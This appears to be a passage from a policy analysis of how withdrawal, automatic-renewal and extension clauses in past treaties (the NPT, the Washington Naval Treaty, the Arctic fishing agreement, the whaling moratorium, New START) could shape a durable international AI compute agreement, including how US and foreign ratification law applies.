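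Those inspections have largely stopped in Iran, where only the Bushehr power plant is still open to inspectors. The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot verify what happened to uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss wider monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, though it promised to resume full inspections when conditions allowed (The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)).

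Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group regards the Bushehr inspections as a small concession that keeps diplomacy going while preserving Iran's leverage over its underground sites. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, stresses Iran's fear that information from inspectors could help its enemies choose targets. Both explanations appear in Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), and both may be right. Either way, Iran has gained much of the secrecy of withdrawal without giving notice that it will leave. Withdrawing would end its legal duty to forgo nuclear weapons, but Iran could then no longer use the threat of leaving as leverage.

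If Iran gave notice, it would have a much better case than North Korea had. Attacks on nuclear facilities are extraordinary and closely related to the subject of the treaty, and they plainly affect the country's security. Article X.1 does not limit withdrawal to cases where the treaty is breached or nuclear weapons are supplied to other states. Egypt took that narrower view in 1966, and under it even these attacks might not be enough.

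### Proposals to make exit costlier

North Korea's exit prompted several governments to bring proposals for discouraging further withdrawals to the 2005 NPT review conference, which adopted none of them. Bunn and Timerbaev describe most of these proposals. Russia supported political measures to make states take more responsibility for a decision to leave, as long as nobody revised the treaty.

Some of the proposals would take back what a state had gained from membership, to prevent it from importing a reactor on the promise of peaceful use, then leaving and using it for weapons. The European Union proposed freezing any equipment and material that a departing state had obtained from abroad, so that they could be dismantled or sent back. Japan wanted suppliers to secure in advance a right to the return or "neutralization" of what they had supplied.

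This would deter a state that depends on imports, but it would have had less effect on North Korea. The Soviet Union trained North Korean engineers in the 1950s and supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. By the time North Korea left, it could mine its own uranium and had built its own reactors and plutonium plant. Suppliers can reclaim fuel and machines, but not the knowledge they have passed on. Suppliers of AI chips would have the same difficulty, because a state could return the chips and keep the models it had trained on them.

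The European Union also proposed that all of a departing state's civilian nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, should stay under inspection and in peaceful use. Bunn and Timerbaev endorse this even for withdrawals that do not threaten the peace. But the standard NPT inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state is a party to the treaty. Pilat finds that a collapse of the whole treaty would leave a similar gap. Fallback arrangements might cover some imported materials and facilities, but large amounts of nuclear material have none, and he doubts that the existing ones would be enforceable. Only an older type of inspection agreement, which the IAEA uses for states outside the NPT, would clearly continue. Continued inspection therefore needs a separate agreement that the state signs while it is still a member and that does not lapse when it leaves.

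Other proposals relied on the Security Council. The United States wanted the Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that a notice trigger immediate verification of the state's compliance, on the Council's orders if necessary. The European Union wanted members to affirm that a withdrawal could be a threat to international peace and security, a finding that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorize force under the UN Charter.

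The Security Council adopted parts of this program in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and encouraged suppliers to demand the right to take back their exports. But it promised only to take up the matter, and any permanent member could still veto a response, as China probably would have done in 2003.

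### Would a harder exit deter members?

Governments that oppose these measures, including many non-aligned members of the NPT, argue that the measures rewrite Article X and take away part of a right that states relied on when they joined. The broader objection rests on Helfer's point that governments join treaties more readily when they can leave. The history of the clause supports this, since American negotiators in 1963 thought a right to withdraw was important for winning the Senate's consent. The statistics on environmental agreements are less clear, because states were not more likely to sign those with short notice periods.

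The objection is weaker against penalties that only take back the benefits of membership. A state that joins in good faith and stays loses nothing by agreeing to return equipment if it leaves. A state that plans to collect the technology and leave has good reason to refuse, but deterring it from joining would be an advantage. A government that worries about others cheating will still want to be able to leave easily, so the penalties should not apply when it withdraws because of another party's proven breach.

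The argument is more convincing against measures that try to keep a state in a treaty, such as a Security Council order to remain a member. Powerful governments are unlikely to accept such measures for themselves, and the Council could not impose them on a permanent member, because that member would veto the order. Council review might restrain Iran or a smaller AI developer, but not the United States or China. If either of them left an AI agreement, any penalty would have to come from measures the remaining members could take on their own, such as withholding chips, manufacturing equipment or access to their markets.

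## Automatic renewal: treaty practice and studies of defaults

Automatic renewal, like a withdrawal clause, requires action only from a government that wants change, because the treaty continues past its first term unless somebody objects. Italy proposed such a rule for the NPT in 1967. Governments have used these clauses for a century, but the clauses differ widely on who may object and what an objection does.

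### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The United States, the British Empire and Japan accepted a battleship ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Under Article XXIII, in the text held by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), the treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936. If no power had given notice two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did, and would then "terminate as regards all the Contracting Powers".

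The drafters seem to have expected the treaty to last a long time, since their tables schedule the replacement of old battleships year by year up to 1942. They also provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the first deadline. Waiting would not have delayed the treaty's end by much, because notice in March 1935 would have ended it in March 1937. When a treaty renews for fixed periods, a government that misses the deadline may have to wait years for the next one.

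Japan wanted to abolish the ratio but did not want to end the treaty alone. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the note that accompanied the notice, Saito explained that Tokyo had asked all the powers to give notice together. None agreed, so Japan was "constrained to act singly". He added that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy.

Washington's reaction was mild. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but said that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". Strictly, the treaty didn't need renewing, since it would have continued if Japan had not given notice. The head of the American delegation in London, Norman Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, had advised against punishing Japan for "something she has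 a legal right to do". He contrasted this with Japan's violation of a separate treaty on China, which he called illegal. Having a legal way out made it easier for Japan to leave without a penalty.

The two years' notice gave the powers time to negotiate a replacement, but Japan left the London naval conference on 15 January 1936, when its proposals failed to win general support, according to a chronology on ibiblio. Japanese designers had meanwhile begun work on the Yamato class, battleships of nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. The treaty did not restrict design work, so this broke no rule. A shipyard laid the first keel in November 1937, less than a year after the treaty ended.

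UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* lists only one denunciation, Japan's, which released all five powers. This made sense because a treaty that continued among the other four would have restricted the American and British fleets while Japan built without limits. The United States, France and Britain, with members of the Commonwealth, signed a new treaty in March 1936. It was due to end on 31 December 1942, after a 1941 conference to frame a successor, as the copy in the National Library of New Zealand shows, but the Second World War intervened.

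### The US–Japan security treaty

The US-Japan *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* of January 1960 lets American forces use bases in Japan and commits the United States to help defend the country. Article X keeps the treaty in force until both governments think the United Nations can keep the peace in the area. But once the treaty has run for ten years, either government can announce that it wants to end it, and the treaty then terminates one year later. A 1921 pact on islands in the Pacific used much the same formula, with ten years followed by twelve months' notice.

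Japan's ratification of the treaty in 1960 was bitterly contested. Demonstrators surrounded the Diet, Japan's parliament, and Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi resigned soon afterwards. The upper house never voted on the treaty. Under the constitution, the lower house's approval stands if the upper house does not act within thirty days, so even the original approval relied partly on a default.

The first ten years of the US-Japan security treaty were to end in June 1970. The two governments could agree on another fixed term, or do nothing and let the treaty continue under Article X. According to Kono Yasuko's *日米安全保障条約改定の歴史的意義* (2010), the State and Defense Departments decided in 1966 to do nothing, because even a slight change would have meant debates in the Diet and the US Senate. Those debates might have forced the governments to reveal compromises they had made while negotiating the treaty.

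Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party took until 1969 to choose automatic extension, because one group wanted a second fixed term of ten years. That May, *Policy Toward Japan*, a presidential directive signed by Henry Kissinger (1969), confirmed that the United States would let the treaty "continue without amendment after 1970".

Automatic extension let either government leave on a year's notice from June 1970, while a second fixed term would have bound both until 1980. Both accepted the weaker guarantee to avoid another vote. Neither has given notice, and the treaty is still in force 66 years after it began. The Senate has never had to vote on the treaty's duration again, because the text it approved in 1960 had no fixed end.

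This precedent is encouraging for an AI agreement because the default spared the treaty a damaging debate, but it is limited because the default was never tested against a government that wanted to leave. The two governments were allies, and both wanted the treaty to continue. The opposition was inside Japan, and it had weakened by the late 1960s. Kono thinks most of the Japanese public had by then tacitly accepted that the treaty was useful, and the governing party won about 300 seats in the election of December 1969.

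### The Arctic fishing agreement

The closest thing in current treaty practice to a pause on a new technology may be a 2018 agreement on commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Ice covered the area all year until recently, and nobody has ever fished there commercially. Nine states and the European Union agreed to keep their commercial fleets out until there are proper rules for managing a fishery, and to run a joint research program to find out whether the area could support one.

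Article 13 of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, as published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, sets a first term of 16 years. The agreement then continues for successive five-year extensions unless a party formally objects, either at the last meeting before a term or extension ends or in writing at least six months before the end. The agreement took effect in June 2021, so its first term runs to June 2037.

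One objection therefore ends the agreement for all ten parties. But Article 12 separately lets a party withdraw at any time on six months' notice, and the agreement then continues among the others. A dissatisfied government that only wants to fish might prefer to withdraw while the agreement still restricts fishing by the other nine. A government that wanted to force everyone to negotiate would object instead.

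The drafters hoped the agreement would not end but included terms in case it did. If the parties replace it with a permanent fisheries body, they must provide for "an effective transition". If it lapses without a replacement, the parties recognize the importance of continuing to cooperate under the general law of the sea, though this would not keep the ban in place.

David Balton (2026), in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, reports that the moratorium still holds and that the ten parties have met every year since 2022. Russian experts have taken part each time, most recently in Brussels in June 2026, even though the invasion of Ukraine has stopped most other Arctic cooperation. Balton chaired the negotiations, so he is not a neutral judge, but the meetings are documented.

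The agreement has had an easy start, however. Its parties gave up commercial fishing in an area where there was none, and the preamble says that such fishing is unlikely to become viable there in the near future. AI developers would be giving up something they already profit from. The renewal clause is also still untested. In 2037 the parties will have 16 years of research to consult, and if it shows large stocks of valuable fish, they will be much more tempted to object.

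### From ten-year renewals to permanence

The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 lets the United States and Britain share nuclear weapons information and materials. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) explains that only Article III bis, on transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, had an end date, though people often describe the whole agreement as having come up for renewal every ten years.

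The article also did not renew automatically, so the governments had to negotiate and approve an amendment changing the year each time. The Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* reproduces the one that replaced "2004" with "2014". A decade later, another amendment, published by the UK government, replaced "2014" with "2024". In July 2024 the two sides removed the date. Article 5 of the new amendment, as published by the UK government (2024), deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout Article III bis.

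The amendment went to the British Parliament on 26 July 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, it would pass automatically unless either house voted against it before 23 October. In Washington, four senators from both parties proposed putting the extension into the annual defense bill. Both houses of Congress had to vote for that bill, whereas Parliament could let the indefinite extension pass without a vote.

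Some members of Parliament objected to making the agreement permanent. In a motion on the UK Parliament site, with 27 signatures, they complained that permanence removes "the current regular review and opportunity for amendment and expiry" and argued that the agreement violates the NPT. The governments had used the ten-year deadlines to make other changes. The 2014 amendment, for example, also revised the provisions on submarine reactors. In 2024 an official, Joe Pitt-Rashid, told a committee of peers that since the governments were already making the treaty "enduring", it made sense to add provisions that might be helpful later (UK Parliament published the exchange). Without a deadline, something else will have to prompt technical updates.

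The agreement began with a time limit and became permanent slowly, through a new amendment that both countries had to approve. The amendment succeeded after three decades of routine renewals between close allies, a history that an AI agreement among rivals could hardly count on.

### Who may object, and what happens next

Automatic renewal clauses differ most in what happens when a party objects. Suppose an AI agreement has ten parties, like the Arctic agreement, and its first term is about to end.

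| Objection rule | One party objects | Four parties object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any party can end the treaty for all | The treaty ends for all ten | The treaty ends for all ten | Arctic fishing agreement |
| An objector leaves alone | Nine remain bound | Six remain bound | Genocide Convention |
| A majority must object | All ten remain bound | All ten remain bound | Indonesia's 1995 proposal for the NPT |

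If any party can end the treaty for everyone, each has a veto at every renewal. Suppose a treaty has ten parties, and each has a 5 percent chance of objecting at each renewal, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the treaty has about a 40 percent chance of ending at its first renewal and about a 79 percent chance of ending within three. With two parties, the chance would be just under 10 percent at each renewal, which may partly explain why the rule has worked well for the United States and Japan.

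If ending the treaty takes six objections, the same assumptions put the chance of that at about three in a million. The real chance is higher because governments do not decide independently, and a crisis or a technical breakthrough could turn six of them against the treaty in the same month. The majority rule still protects a treaty best against a few unhappy members, since it keeps them in against their will. If they also have a right to withdraw, it works much like the rule under which only the objectors leave, except that a government may have to give its reasons or wait out a notice period.

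The compromise of letting only the objectors leave may lead other parties to leave too. Six parties remain in the second row, but if two of them are willing to be bound only while at least eight parties are, they will also go, leaving four. It also matters which parties object, as the two departures from the Open Skies Treaty showed. If an AI agreement makes little sense without both the United States and China, the Washington rule, under which one party's notice frees everyone, better reflects what the agreement needs in order to work.

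The drafters could apply different rules to different parties. An objection by either of the two leading AI states could end the compute cap for everyone, while an objection by any other party would release only that party. This would give the two leading states more power than the rest, but they would have that power whatever the treaty's wording.

### Limits that take a large majority to undo

Some limits last because their opponents cannot gather enough votes to remove them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7, one vote more than it needed.

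Under the decision, the ban was to be "kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and the commission was to assess its effects by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other limits. Scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the commission endorsed in 1994 but has never used to reopen commercial whaling. Under the voting rule, the limits stayed at zero if a review ended in disagreement.

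In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so it stayed in force. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the following year and now hunts whales in its own waters. Norway had objected to the moratorium at the start, so the whaling convention did not bind it to comply, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

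The whaling moratorium has lasted four decades, and few temporary measures have lasted as long. Its opponents have some reason to feel cheated, since the promised review could produce a change only if most of the ban's supporters agreed to one. An AI agreement would invite the same complaint if it promised to review its limits but required three quarters of the members to agree before relaxing them. Governments may be less willing to accept such a promise after seeing how the whaling review turned out.

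The Antarctic mining ban is even harder to undo. Under Article 7 of the 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." In 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, the procedure for amending it changes. The ban itself does not expire then, though people often say it does.

1. Until 2048, a change needs the consent of all the consultative parties, the states that have a vote on Antarctic matters.
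2. From 2048, any consultative party can call a review conference. A change needs a majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991.
3. The change takes effect only if three quarters of the consultative parties ratify it, including every one of those 26.
4. The mining ban also stays in place until there is a binding system for regulating mining.

The protocol does allow withdrawal. If a conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, any party may then give notice and leave two years later. A determined state could therefore be free to mine in about 2053. States have not yet had much reason to try, because mining under the Antarctic ice would be very expensive. The protocol is good evidence that states will sign a nearly permanent ban on something they are not doing, but weaker evidence that they will keep such a ban once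 it starts to cost them money.

### Active renewal at the World Trade Organization

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", which include downloads of software, films and music. The promise was to last until the next ministerial conference, where ministers could extend it by consensus. Unlike the whaling moratorium, which continues by default, this promise lapses if any one of the more than 160 members refuses to renew it.

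The risk became apparent almost at once, when the Seattle conference of 1999 collapsed without extending the moratorium. The moratorium's legal status was in doubt until ministers met again in Doha in 2001. It was in doubt again after the Cancún conference failed in 2003, until members restored it in July 2004. Members had disagreed mainly about other issues, above all farm trade in 2003, and had not decided in either case to start taxing downloads.

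Repeated renewal also meant that the moratorium's critics could demand concessions each time it came up. India, South Africa and Indonesia complained that it cost developing countries revenue as trade moved online. Indonesia went further in 2018 and added digital goods to its tariff schedule at a rate of zero. This complied with the moratorium, but Indonesia could raise the rate quickly if the moratorium ended. At Abu Dhabi in 2024, ministers extended the moratorium only until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Any further extension would require a new consensus.

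If the members had adopted the same promise in 1998 with a rule that it continued until a majority voted to end it, the failures at Seattle and Cancún would not have interrupted it. The snapback procedure for sanctions on Iran depended on the same choice of default. But some members accepted the moratorium because it was temporary, and they might have refused a promise that they could not later end alone.

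### Do defaults influence governments?

In all these cases the default may have worked only by changing who needed votes. Psychologists have also found that people tend to stay with a default even when changing it would take almost no effort. If governments do this too, the choice of default matters beyond its effect on who needs votes.

The legal scholar Jean Galbraith looked for such an effect in *Treaty Options* (2013). Many treaties let each state decide whether the International Court of Justice may hear disputes about them. Some, such as the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, give the court jurisdiction over a state only if it opts in by declaration. Others, such as the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, give the court jurisdiction unless the state opts out. Either way, the government faces the same choice and can make it with a short written statement when it joins.

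Galbraith found that about 5 percent of states accepted the court's jurisdiction when they had to opt in, and about 80 percent when they had to opt out. She argues that theories of states as rational actors do not explain this gap well, because the wording of the option should hardly matter to a government that knows what it wants.

The two groups of treaties differ in other ways, though. Negotiators may choose an opt-in clause because they know most governments dislike the court, and an opt-out clause when they expect little resistance. Opting out can also look like bad faith, whereas failing to opt in attracts no attention. A perfectly rational government would take that political drawback into account.

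Experiments on individuals avoid the first problem because researchers can assign the default at random. The best synthesis is *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), in which Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of this size implies that if half of a group would choose an option when they had to opt in, about three quarters would end up with it when they had to opt out. The results varied a good deal, and a few studies found no effect or a reversed one.

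An average effect of 0.68 would raise acceptance from 5 percent to only about 17 percent, not to the 80 percent Galbraith found. Governments may be far more sensitive to defaults than the people in these experiments, but it seems more likely that much of the gap comes from differences between the treaties and from the political consequences of opting out. The average of 0.68 may also be too high, because researchers tend to publish the experiments that work. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of experiments on nudges of all kinds, they found little average effect left, though defaults were only one kind.

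Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons why defaults work. People may take the default as a recommendation, feel that they already have it and would lose something by switching, or want to avoid the effort of deciding. Each reason has some counterpart in government. Japan's wish for a joint notice in 1934 suggests that it did not want to be seen rejecting an arrangement the others still endorsed. A government that leaves a treaty must defend the loss of whatever the treaty provided. A foreign ministry can draft a notice in an afternoon, but getting a cabinet, a coalition or a legislature to agree may take months. Washington deliberately let its treaty with Japan run on in 1970 to avoid that effort.

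Defaults can have a strong effect even when the stakes are high. When one American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, participation rose from 49 to 86 percent, as Madrian and Shea reported in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). For most of those employees, whether to join was among the larger financial decisions they would make. But many people put off saving for retirement because nothing forces them to decide this year. Governments, by contrast, assign officials to watch treaty deadlines, and Japan met its deadline in 1934 with two days to spare.

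Expertise may matter more. Löfgren and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment at a conference of environmental economists, who could pay to offset the emissions from their travel. Changing the default had no significant effect on how many paid. The participants knew the subject and probably already had an opinion. Officials deciding whether to stay in an AI agreement would be more like them than like new employees filling in a pension form.

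The governments in Galbraith's study were also deciding about something that rarely affects them, since most treaties never lead to a case before the court. When one does, a government may reconsider its choice. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights, but it withdrew its acceptance in 2005, the year after it lost a case to Mexico concerning Mexicans on death row.

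A default is therefore likely to have most influence on members that are fairly content, divided at home or busy with something else. In an agreement with thirty parties, that could describe most of them at any renewal, and automatic renewal would avoid the need for thirty separate decisions. It would do little to stop a government from leaving if that government believed it was about to take a decisive lead in AI. The parts of the clause that are useful against such a government are the length of the notice period and what the other members may do during it.

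## Legal analysis: extending a treaty without a new ratification vote

International law governs what states owe each other when they extend a treaty, but each country's own law determines who may agree to the extension on its behalf. An AI agreement can therefore become permanent without a second ratification vote only if both its text and the domestic law of the most important states allow it.

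### Approval in advance

A legislature that approves a treaty also approves its extension clause, so legislators have already authorized the government to use that clause later. If the treaty has no such clause, or the government wants a longer extension than the clause allows, the government has to amend the treaty, which normally requires the same approval as the original.

American practice follows this distinction fairly closely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study written for the Senate, presidents generally treat an agreement to extend a treaty as a modification and ask for the Senate's consent. In 1981 the Senate approved an extension of only eight months to a treaty with Spain, which kept American forces in their Spanish bases while the two governments negotiated a replacement. The State Department was once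 even stricter with France, which had given notice to end an 1822 commercial convention and then asked to extend it for three months at a time. The department replied that this would modify the treaty and proposed a new one instead.

Governments extended the International Wheat Agreement of 1971 more than half a dozen times, and U.S. presidents routinely sent such extensions to the Senate. The agreement that replaced it, concluded in 1986, included a clause that let members extend it for two years at a time by mutual consent, without formal ratification.

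The extension clause has to be broad enough to cover what the parties later want to do. The NPT's clause listed indefinite extension as an option, while New START's allowed at most five more years. If an AI agreement said only that the parties "may extend" it, critics could argue that legislators had expected a few more years rather than a permanent agreement.

### How a legislature can keep a second vote

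Legislators who dislike extension without a new vote can refuse to give advance approval. The Senate can attach reservations, understandings, declarations and other conditions to its consent (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A reservation changes the United States' obligations to the other parties, so they may object to it. A condition can instead bind the president under domestic law without changing those obligations.

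The Senate has used conditions on its consent to keep control over what presidents do under a treaty. In 1935 it consented to an inter-American arbitration treaty on the understanding that every later agreement to send a dispute to arbitration would need its approval. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 let members invite new states to join, but before recommending it, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee obtained a promise from President Truman to treat each admission as a new treaty and seek the Senate's consent. Senators could demand the same for an AI agreement by consenting to a ten-year term and requiring the president to seek their consent before agreeing to extend it.

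Such a condition works well if an extension needs American agreement, as New START's did. It is much weaker if a majority of the parties can extend the treaty for everyone, as under the NPT. The Senate could control how the United States votes, but the country would still be bound if the other parties outvoted it. To prevent that, the Senate would have to either order the president to withdraw or attach a reservation exempting the United States from any extension it had opposed. The treaty might prohibit reservations, although the Senate has repeatedly declared that negotiators should not accept such prohibitions.

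Officials' statements to senators about an extension clause can also bind a later president. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it required the president to interpret the treaty as the two branches had understood it at the time, including the "authoritative representations" officials had made about its meaning. By the late 1990s the Senate was applying this rule to every treaty it approved. If a secretary of state testified that an AI agreement would return to the Senate before it became permanent, a later president could not easily claim that the clause allowed him or her to skip that step. An administration that wants to use the clause without another vote should say so at the first hearing.

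Congress can also keep control through the domestic law that carries out a treaty. Many treaties create no rules that American courts can enforce until Congress passes legislation, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* points out. A compute cap would restrict private companies, so it would almost certainly need a statute with penalties. If Congress let that statute expire after ten years, the American government would have to win votes in both houses to keep enforcing the treaty, even if the parties had made it permanent. The statute should therefore last as long as the treaty, including any extension.

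### What Congress did in 1977, 1995 and 2021

Presidents have prolonged nuclear limits without a new vote in Congress at least three times. The table also includes the extension of the Spanish treaty for comparison.

| Agreement | Original approval | How governments prolonged it | Congressional vote on prolonging it | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1977 | Joint resolution of both houses, 1972 | Parallel statements by the two governments | None required | No |
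| Treaty with Spain, 1981 | Senate, 1976 | A new agreement for eight months | Senate consent | Yes |
| NPT, 1995 | Senate, 1969 | A decision under its extension clause | None | Yes |
| New START, 2021 | Senate, 2010 | Diplomatic notes under its extension clause | None | Yes |

The Senate approved the NPT in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15 and attached no condition about Article X.2, the extension clause. When the parties made the treaty permanent 26 years later, President Clinton did not submit the decision to the Senate. The disarmament documents that accompanied the extension were only politically binding, so they did not need the Senate's consent either. A binding disarmament timetable would have been an amendment, which governments would have had to ratify.

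The American embassy in Moscow and the Russian Foreign Ministry exchanged notes that extended New START to 5 February 2026 "in accordance with paragraph 2 of Article XIV". The Senate's resolution of consent, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), contains a declaration that the Senate "expects the President to consult" before extending the treaty or withdrawing from it. *Extending New START Should Be Just the Beginning* (DuBois, Kalwani and Vaddi, 2021) describes notice to the Senate's committees as a requirement of the resolution. This overstates the obligation, because the sentence on consultation is among the resolution's declarations, which express the Senate's intent, and not among its conditions, which bind the president.

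Another declaration in the New START resolution asked the president to submit any agreement that materially modified either side's obligations, "including the time frame for implementation". The Senate had dealt with extension separately and asked only for consultation, so an opponent would have had only a weak argument that five more years of limits changed the time frame. The drafters of a resolution on an AI agreement could rule out that argument by stating that an extension under the treaty's own clause is not a modification.

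The 1977 case differed because SALT I's interim agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, had no extension clause. It took effect on 3 October 1972 and was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. In September 1977, with SALT II still under negotiation, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance announced that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the expiring agreement, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. Moscow issued a matching statement.

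President Carter did not ask Congress to approve the statement. Paul Warnke, the director of ACDA, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it expressed an intention and created no legal obligation. Either government could have reversed its position at any time without breaking a treaty. Still, the two sides largely kept to the SALT limits until 1986, when President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe them.

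That is a surprisingly good record for two statements with no legal force, but both governments could count missile silos from satellites and expected a new treaty soon. An AI agreement might require inspectors inside data centers, and a government would have more trouble admitting foreign inspectors without a legal basis. Informal restraint is a poor way to make an agreement permanent, though it is useful for a short gap.

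### Executive agreements and joint resolutions

In 1972 the Department of State recommended sending the permanent ABM Treaty to the Senate for its consent. It recommended that both houses instead approve the SALT I interim agreement by joint resolution, because that agreement was "limited in scope and time". Congress did so, and used the resolution to urge the president not to accept a future treaty that left the United States with smaller strategic forces than the Soviet Union.

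A joint resolution is ordinary legislation, and an agreement that Congress approves this way is called a congressional-executive agreement. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. A joint resolution needs a simple majority in each house, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. In practice, a joint resolution therefore needs about seven fewer senators than a treaty, but the president must also win over the House of Representatives. For an agreement with strong support in the House, the lower Senate threshold could still determine whether it is approved.

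Presidents also make some executive agreements on their own constitutional authority. According to the 2001 Congressional Research Service study, they can extend these agreements without involving Congress. If Congress authorized an agreement, it may set rules for extending it. For example, a 1976 fisheries law barred the government from renewing or extending certain fishing agreements unless they met the law's conditions.

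The president has less freedom in arms control. A law dating from 1961, now section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, prohibits any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The only exceptions are actions under the treaty power and actions that Congress authorizes by further legislation.

Each of the three nuclear cases is compatible with that law. The 1995 and 2021 extensions were made under treaties the Senate had approved, and the 1977 statements imposed no obligations on the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) similarly noted that a nonbinding pledge to keep New START's limits might not require Senate action.

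It is less clear how the law would apply to AI. A cap on training runs by private companies does not look like a limit on armaments. But if the cap also covered models that the Department of Defense trains for military use, opponents could plausibly call it a militarily significant limit. The law refers to action taken under statutes, so a president might also claim that it does not cover an agreement made on constitutional authority alone. An administration that relied on either argument would risk the whole agreement on an untested point. A treaty or joint resolution would avoid that risk.

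The Senate prefers treaties for arms limits and has sometimes been able to insist on them. Its New START resolution declares that further militarily significant limits "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power", though the 1961 law also allows legislation. In 1996 the Clinton administration wanted both houses to approve changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe by simple majorities, and the Justice Department advised that this was lawful. The Senate objected, and its leaders obtained a promise that the changes would come to the Senate as a treaty. Their leverage was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the administration badly wanted and the Senate was still deciding whether to take up. The Senate then added a condition so that no president could cite the Senate's earlier resolutions as support for approving such changes by simple majorities.

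### Russia, the United Kingdom and China

An extension that needs no vote in the United States may need one in another country. Russian law required parliament to approve the New START extension even though the treaty provided for an extension. Reif and Bugos report that officials had warned this could take weeks or months. The Kremlin sent a bill to parliament on 26 January 2021, each chamber passed it in less than a day, and Putin signed it on 29 January. Parliament also passed a law when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. These votes were no real obstacle because the president controlled the outcome, but an AI agreement should leave time for such votes in case they take longer.

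In the United Kingdom, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Parliament does not have to vote. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, the government can explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can vote against it again. The House of Lords alone cannot block ratification permanently.

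The act excludes decisions made under a treaty, unless they amend or replace the treaty. An indefinite extension under an existing clause, like the NPT's, would probably fall outside the procedure. The 2024 change to the British-American nuclear agreement deleted its end date, which was an amendment and therefore had to go through the procedure.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months, between the annual sessions of the full congress. China's 1990 law on making treaties applies the same procedures to amending or leaving them. The committee is very unlikely to resist an agreement that China's leaders want. Renewal under an existing clause seems simpler. China's 2001 friendship treaty with Russia was to last 20 years and then continue for five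 years at a time unless either side objected, and in June 2021 Xi Jinping and Putin announced that it would continue.

The obstacle is therefore mainly in the United States, the only one of these four countries where a minority of one chamber, 34 of 100 senators, can defeat a treaty. An extension clause is far more useful to a president who would otherwise need 67 votes than to one who can get a law passed in three days.

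### Provisional application and technical adjustments

Governments sometimes need a treaty to operate before their legislatures have acted. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force. DuBois and colleagues saw provisional application as Russia's fallback in 2021 if its parliament missed the 5 February deadline. It could also have kept some limits and inspections in place while the Senate considered New START in 2010, if both governments had agreed and American law had allowed it.

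Provisional application can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the mid-1990s. Provisional application can also have serious legal effects. In 1994 Russia signed a treaty protecting energy investments, which it never ratified. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal nevertheless ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion for breaching the treaty while it applied provisionally.

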